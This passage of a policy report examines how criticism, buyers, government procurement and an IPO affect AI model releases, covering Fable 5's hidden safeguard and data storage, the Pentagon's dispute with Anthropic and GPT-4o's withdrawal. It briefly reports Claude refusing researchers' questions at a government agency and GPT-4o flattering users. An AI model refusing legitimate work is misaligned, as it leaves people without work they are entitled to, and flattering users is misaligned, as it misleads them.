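Anthropic stores Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run its safety classifiers, and for up to two years when it suspects a breach of its policies. Some customers could not accept this, and Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. The storage rule was still in place after Anthropic reversed its decision on the hidden safeguard. The company also kept its generally strict approach to blocking requests, though it fixed some absurd results.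 On 10 June, Understanding AI found that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

Nobody appears to have published a study of how often people read system cards, or how often developers act on what readers find. Researchers have mostly studied the cards themselves. The Centre for AI Security and Safety, for instance, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on how open they were and how far outsiders could verify them (Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Such a comparison can show that a card is poor, but not whether a good card has any effect.

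The change log in the Fable 5 card could be a starting point for measuring the effect of public criticism. It lists corrections made on 11 and 25 June, including fixes to mislabelled charts and to an overall risk rating that the summary had given as "low" when the detailed section had "very low". It doesn't identify who spotted each error, so outside readers may have prompted many of these corrections or only one. If developers recorded who prompted each change, researchers could count how many came from outside readers.

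### What makes scrutiny effective

These cases suggest some conditions under which criticism works, though six hand-picked examples can't establish them.

| Criticism | What critics could point to | Who could leave | What a fix required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | One paragraph in the card | Researchers and software developers | Extending an existing visible fallback | Reversal announced the next day |
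| Fable 5's data storage | A stated storage period | Business customers | Another way to run the classifiers | No change at the time |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users' own conversations | ChatGPT users | Restoring the previous version | Withdrawal began after three days |
| GPT-4o's removal | A missing model | Paying subscribers | Restoring the model | Back within days |
| GPT-4.1's missing card | A missing document | Few had reason to | Writing a card | No change |
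| Grok's edited photographs | Public images | Users, but victims gained little by leaving | Limiting a popular feature | Limits in two steps, with regulators involved |

A specific finding helps critics because a company can't answer it with a general statement about taking safety seriously. Anthropic's critics, for example, could quote the exact sentence they wanted changed. But GPT-4.1's critics also had a specific complaint, and OpenAI could have published a short system card with little downside beyond the precedent for later models. These critics lacked the support of customers who cared enough to leave, since developers who wanted a cheaper or faster model could use GPT-4.1 without a card.

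The two complaints about Fable 5 seem to differ in how hard they were to fix. Anthropic already had a visible fallback for hacking and biology, so it could extend that system to a third kind of request. Its classifiers depended on stored data, so conceding on storage would have meant redesigning them or weakening a safeguard. OpenAI's fixes were also easy because it still had the older versions. Paul Roetzer of Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an openly released GPT-4o.

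The press covered every case in the table, so the table cannot show how much press interest matters. A complaint that no reporter took up would be hard to find afterwards. In the Fable 5 case, reporters spread the complaint, and their questions also gave Anthropic a reason to state a position quickly and publicly.

### Whether scrutiny rewards saying less

Anthropic faced this criticism because it had disclosed the safeguard. A company that weakened its model's answers without saying so in its system card would probably have avoided criticism, at least for a while. If other developers conclude that disclosure invites criticism, public scrutiny could make system cards less informative.

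A year earlier, Fortune (2025) suggested that other companies might become less forthcoming after Anthropic's frank account of alarming behaviour by Claude Opus 4 attracted unwelcome attention. It noted that OpenAI and Google had already held back system cards. But they did so in March and April 2025, before Anthropic published the Opus 4 card in May, so the reaction to that card can't have caused those decisions. Companies may disclose little for many reasons, such as a rushed launch.

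Anthropic's later conduct also counts against the objection. It published the much longer Fable 5 card, and when it revised that card, it noted the change at the front and kept a section on problems with the original safeguard. OpenAI responded to criticism of its first explanation in 2025 by publishing more. Most of Anthropic's critics in June objected to the secrecy towards users, which a developer can avoid by telling users when a safeguard applies.

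However, companies that have built their reputation on openness have more to lose by disclosing less, so Anthropic may be a poor guide to how others will behave. The temptation to disclose less also depends on whether outsiders could discover the practice. OpenAI could not have hidden GPT-4o's flattery, because users saw it in ordinary conversations. A slightly worse answer to about one request in 3,000 looks like an ordinary mistake, and even an expert would struggle to prove it was deliberate. Outsiders can learn about practices like this only from the developer or from an employee willing to speak. California's launch report might not reveal them, since it covers catastrophic risks and a developer could argue that a restriction on building competing models falls outside that category.

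## What buyers and investors ask for before they commit

Business customers can question a developer before they buy and refuse to sign until they get good answers, whereas public criticism usually comes after people have seen the model. Banks and hospitals routinely make such demands of suppliers because regulators hold them responsible for what those suppliers do with their data. Most of their questions concern the company and its cloud service, not a particular model, so a poor answer is more likely to delay one customer's purchase than the model's launch.

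### How a bank or hospital checks a supplier

Each buyer first decides what data a model will handle and how much harm a mistake could do. A bank might want a new model to summarise customers' complaints, while a hospital might want the same model to draft discharge letters. A tool that reads patient records gets a much longer check than one that rewrites advertisements.

The buyer then sends a security questionnaire, which can include hundreds of questions about encryption, staff access, backups and past breaches. Large developers keep standard answers ready and point to their reports and certificates. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, usually several months. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023,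 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks.

Neither certificate shows that a particular model is safe. A developer that holds both can normally add a new model to the same service without waiting for new certificates, but a young company with no Type 2 report may miss out on months of sales to banks, even if its model is good. TechTarget notes that SOC 2 began as a voluntary scheme and became an important factor in buying decisions.

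The buyer then asks whether the developer will train on its prompts, how long it will keep them, who can read them and in which country. US law requires a hospital to have a signed privacy agreement with any supplier that handles identifiable patient records on its behalf. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to name the countries or regions where the supplier will store and process data. If a developer at first runs a new model only in American data centres, a European bank may have to wait to use it even though the model is on sale in Europe.

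The buyer also wants test results. It can read the system card, but CAISI does not share its findings with buyers, and no general test shows how the model will handle a particular hospital's letters. A hospital buyer might run the old and new models on a thousand past cases and have doctors mark the errors. Only the hospital can run this test, and it can't start until it has access to the new model.

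Finally, the two sides negotiate the contract. A bank that has tested one version of a model wants notice before the developer replaces it. Lawyers also argue about liability, because standard cloud contracts often cap what the supplier owes at about a year's fees, and a serious data leak could cost a bank far more. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) advises buyers to specify in the contract who bears the burden if a government review delays a model. The Fable 5 outage also gave buyers reason to arrange a second supplier.

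| Item | Does the developer need it at launch? | Who waits if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the questionnaire | Usually has them already | The buyer that asked |
| SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 | Only to win cautious customers, and seldom anew for each model | Most regulated buyers |
| Data retention and location | Yes, because the service can't run without a rule | Buyers that need stricter terms |
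| Developer's own test results | Yes, where a law requires a launch report | Possibly everyone |
| Buyer's own tests | No | That buyer |
| Notice of changes, liability | Standard terms only | Buyers that want different terms |

A short release delay matters least to the most careful buyers, because much of this work can go on before the model is available. Suppose a bank needs 60 days to agree on a contract and then 30 days to test the model. If the launch slips by 13 days, the longest delay the government could have caused to GPT-5.6 during its preview, the bank loses no time as long as the model still arrives within the first 60 days.

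### What US federal agencies have to ask for

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules under which civilian agencies buy AI, issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires them to test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects before relying on them. M-25-22 covers purchases. It requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and requires agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier.

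A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed on 11 December 2025 and carried out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI". An agency that buys a large language model must obtain at least:

- the vendor's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that breach the government's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

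Agencies may ask for more detail about training and evaluation, but OMB discourages them from demanding especially sensitive material such as model weights. A developer that publishes a system card on launch day already has much of what OMB memo M-26-04 requires. The memo's requirements apply only to sales to the government, so a developer that lacks a required document can still release its model to everyone else.

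Federal buyers have a separate requirement for cloud security. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), officials authorise a cloud service, not the model that runs on it. A developer can seek its own authorisation or sell through a cloud company that already has one. Either way, federal staff may get a new model weeks or months after the public does, but the process doesn't delay the public launch.

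The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed much more demanding terms in March 2026. Its draft clause set strict rules on data, gave the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. It also limited suppliers to American AI systems and made contractors responsible for the developers whose models they resell. A developer that accepted such terms might have to build a government version with fewer refusals, which would change the model's safeguards for one customer without necessarily affecting its launch date.

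In Britain, the buyer does more of the paperwork. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The record explains what the tool does, who supplied it and how staff oversee it. Departments publish it once the tool is in trial or regular use, so the standard can't delay a model's release. But the public can read these records, whereas the American memoranda mainly provide information to the agency and its staff.

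### The Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions

In the best-documented dispute between a large buyer and a developer, the buyer wanted fewer limits on a model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

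In February 2026, Amodei publicly argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that AI-driven mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the Pentagon had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The disagreement was therefore more about who should be able to forbid these uses than about what the military planned to do.

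Hegseth announced late that month that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Hegseth's first announcement, giving the Pentagon another supplier. Hegseth relied on a military procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018. The designation covered contractors as well as the Pentagon. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that officials had told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems and from work they delivered to the government.

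Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the procurement law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1.

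The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe, the government pointed to an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and showed that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that FASCSA doesn't require a supplier to have hostile intent.

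The majority also accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude, since it had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This was the weaker part of the government's case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

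Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials wrote in support of the company that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before giving reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

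The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The FASCSA designation remained in force in the meantime.

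The dispute changed who could use Claude, but no public evidence shows that it delayed a launch. Anthropic kept both restrictions, although it claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The effect on other developers could be larger. The former officials warned that companies may avoid setting safeguards if one that the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The ruling gives this prediction some support. The judges treated Claude's refusals as evidence of risk, which gives developers that want military contracts a reason to make their models refuse less.

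### How customers changed Fable 5's data rule

Buyers had a clearer effect on the rule that let Anthropic keep Claude Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days. Many companies were used to "zero retention", under which a supplier deletes such data at once. Anthropic wrote that the rule would "be unpopular" with these customers and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

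Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. Customers complained on social media. Bloomberg reported in August that Anthropic was working on another system, and the company released an early version on 23 November, more than five months after the launch.

Metz's headline is misleading, because the data still exist for 30 days. The change is in who holds them:

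1. The customer stores its prompts and answers with its own cloud provider and keeps the encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the stored data for about 15 minutes to look for signs of a sophisticated attack.
3. If it finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation and decides how to respond.
4. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the data.

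This meets most of the buyers' objection but gives up some oversight. A customer will want to act on an alert if a criminal has stolen an employee's password, but a customer who is the attacker also gets to decide how to respond. Anthropic might still suspend an account after repeated alerts, though it would have to do so without seeing the conversations that triggered them.

The case for crediting buyers is strong. Anthropic had predicted that they would object, they did, and a competitor offered them an alternative. The company then designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms. Yeni Şafak reports in *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% to 45% between the second and third quarters, which may partly reflect lost buyers. thezvi lists the data rule among the likely reasons, along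 with unpopular releases in the Opus line and strong competition from Astra, so it is impossible to say how much of the slowdown the rule caused.

Fable 5's launch date did not change. Anthropic released the model with a rule that was quick to apply, and took until November to build one that cautious customers could accept. Satisfying those customers first might have delayed the release by several months. Banks that could not accept outside storage had to wait that long anyway.

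Other differences between business and consumer releases are harder to trace to buyers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 to free and individual paying users from 7 August 2025 but told Enterprise and Edu customers to expect it a week later. Large organisations often like time to prepare, but OpenAI did not say they had asked for the delay. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available through its API, where business customers had built software on it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model from its own API. These terms suit buyers who need time to retest their software, and commercial pressure is a likely reason for them, but no published contract or request shows who first asked for them.

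### What surveys and contracts leave out

Surveys of business buyers might show how common such demands are, but the firms that run them often have a stake in the answers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Of these, 11% said they had switched model vendors in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had made no change. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier.

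The two results seem to conflict, since a company that uses five models can easily leave one supplier. But it can move work between models without cancelling a contract, and its managers might not call that switching. An investor in a model developer may prefer results that show loyal customers or fast growth, and the 100 or 150 people it can reach may not be typical buyers.

McKinsey, which sells advice on AI but doesn't develop frontier models, surveyed a much larger sample of 1,993 people in June and July 2025. Of those whose organisations used AI, 51% reported at least one negative consequence, most often from inaccuracy. This helps explain why buyers want test results. None of the three surveys measured how long buyers would wait for a better-tested model, and managers may not act as they told a pollster they would when a competitor already has the newer model.

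Usage records from 2026 don't rely on what managers say. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Buyers therefore moved large volumes of work to open models quickly, probably the cheaper work. But the figures cover only one platform, and they don't show whether buyers objected to contract terms or wanted to save money.

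Signed contracts would be the best evidence because they contain dated promises, but companies keep most of them secret. Outsiders can read standard terms, government rules and whatever comes out in lawsuits, but they rarely see the clauses a large bank negotiated or the requests a developer refused. The public cases are therefore mostly disputes, and a developer could have granted hundreds of requests without anyone outside noticing. Even a published clause promising 90 days' notice before a model's retirement proves only that the customer has that right, not that the developer would otherwise have given less notice.

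### What a stock-market listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must publish facts it would leave out of a product announcement. Anthropic (2026) says it filed a confidential draft of its registration documents on 1 June 2026. It made the documents public on 26 October. It launched, withdrew and restored Fable 5 between those dates, before investors could read the documents.

Investors can sue over materially false statements in these documents, so a company has more reason to be careful in them than in a blog post. But no official vouches for their contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Jay Ritter, an expert on new listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A long list protects a company from later complaints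 that it failed to warn investors, so it may include risks that managers think unlikely.

Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect it better against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced a six-week training delay and gave the security of model weights as one of two reasons. This may have been the same delay or a second one. If it was the same, Anthropic had decided on it by late October, so neither the METR estimate published on 5 November nor the reaction to it can have prompted the decision.

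The prospectus also explains why the company would not want to wait. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay based on how much they use Claude. Many of them can send their work elsewhere without breaking a contract. The five largest customers provided about 21% of revenue in the third quarter, down from 36% in the first. Each can still press for better terms, but Anthropic depends on them less than it did.

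Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. Delaying a new model by a day costs much less than that, because customers keep paying for existing ones. The loss grows if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. The prospectus doesn't estimate the loss from a delay.

Safeguards can cost money in less obvious ways. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. It keeps earning from them while it investigates, so faster enforcement would reduce its income. It also warned that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test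 Subjects* (2026). Even a shareholder who cares only about profit has a reason to accept some testing before launch, given the risk of that expense.

The filing also disclosed that in October the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information about consumer protection, privacy and the safety of Anthropic's products. According to the Indian Express, the scrutiny could lead the company to change how it tests or releases models, or delay launches. A demand for information doesn't itself stop a release, and Anthropic did not name a launch that the demand had affected.

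Now that its shares trade, Anthropic must report its finances every quarter and disclose certain major events within days. Postponing a model is not one of those events, so the company can usually keep its release schedule private. Investors who want faster launches have little formal power over that schedule, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board.
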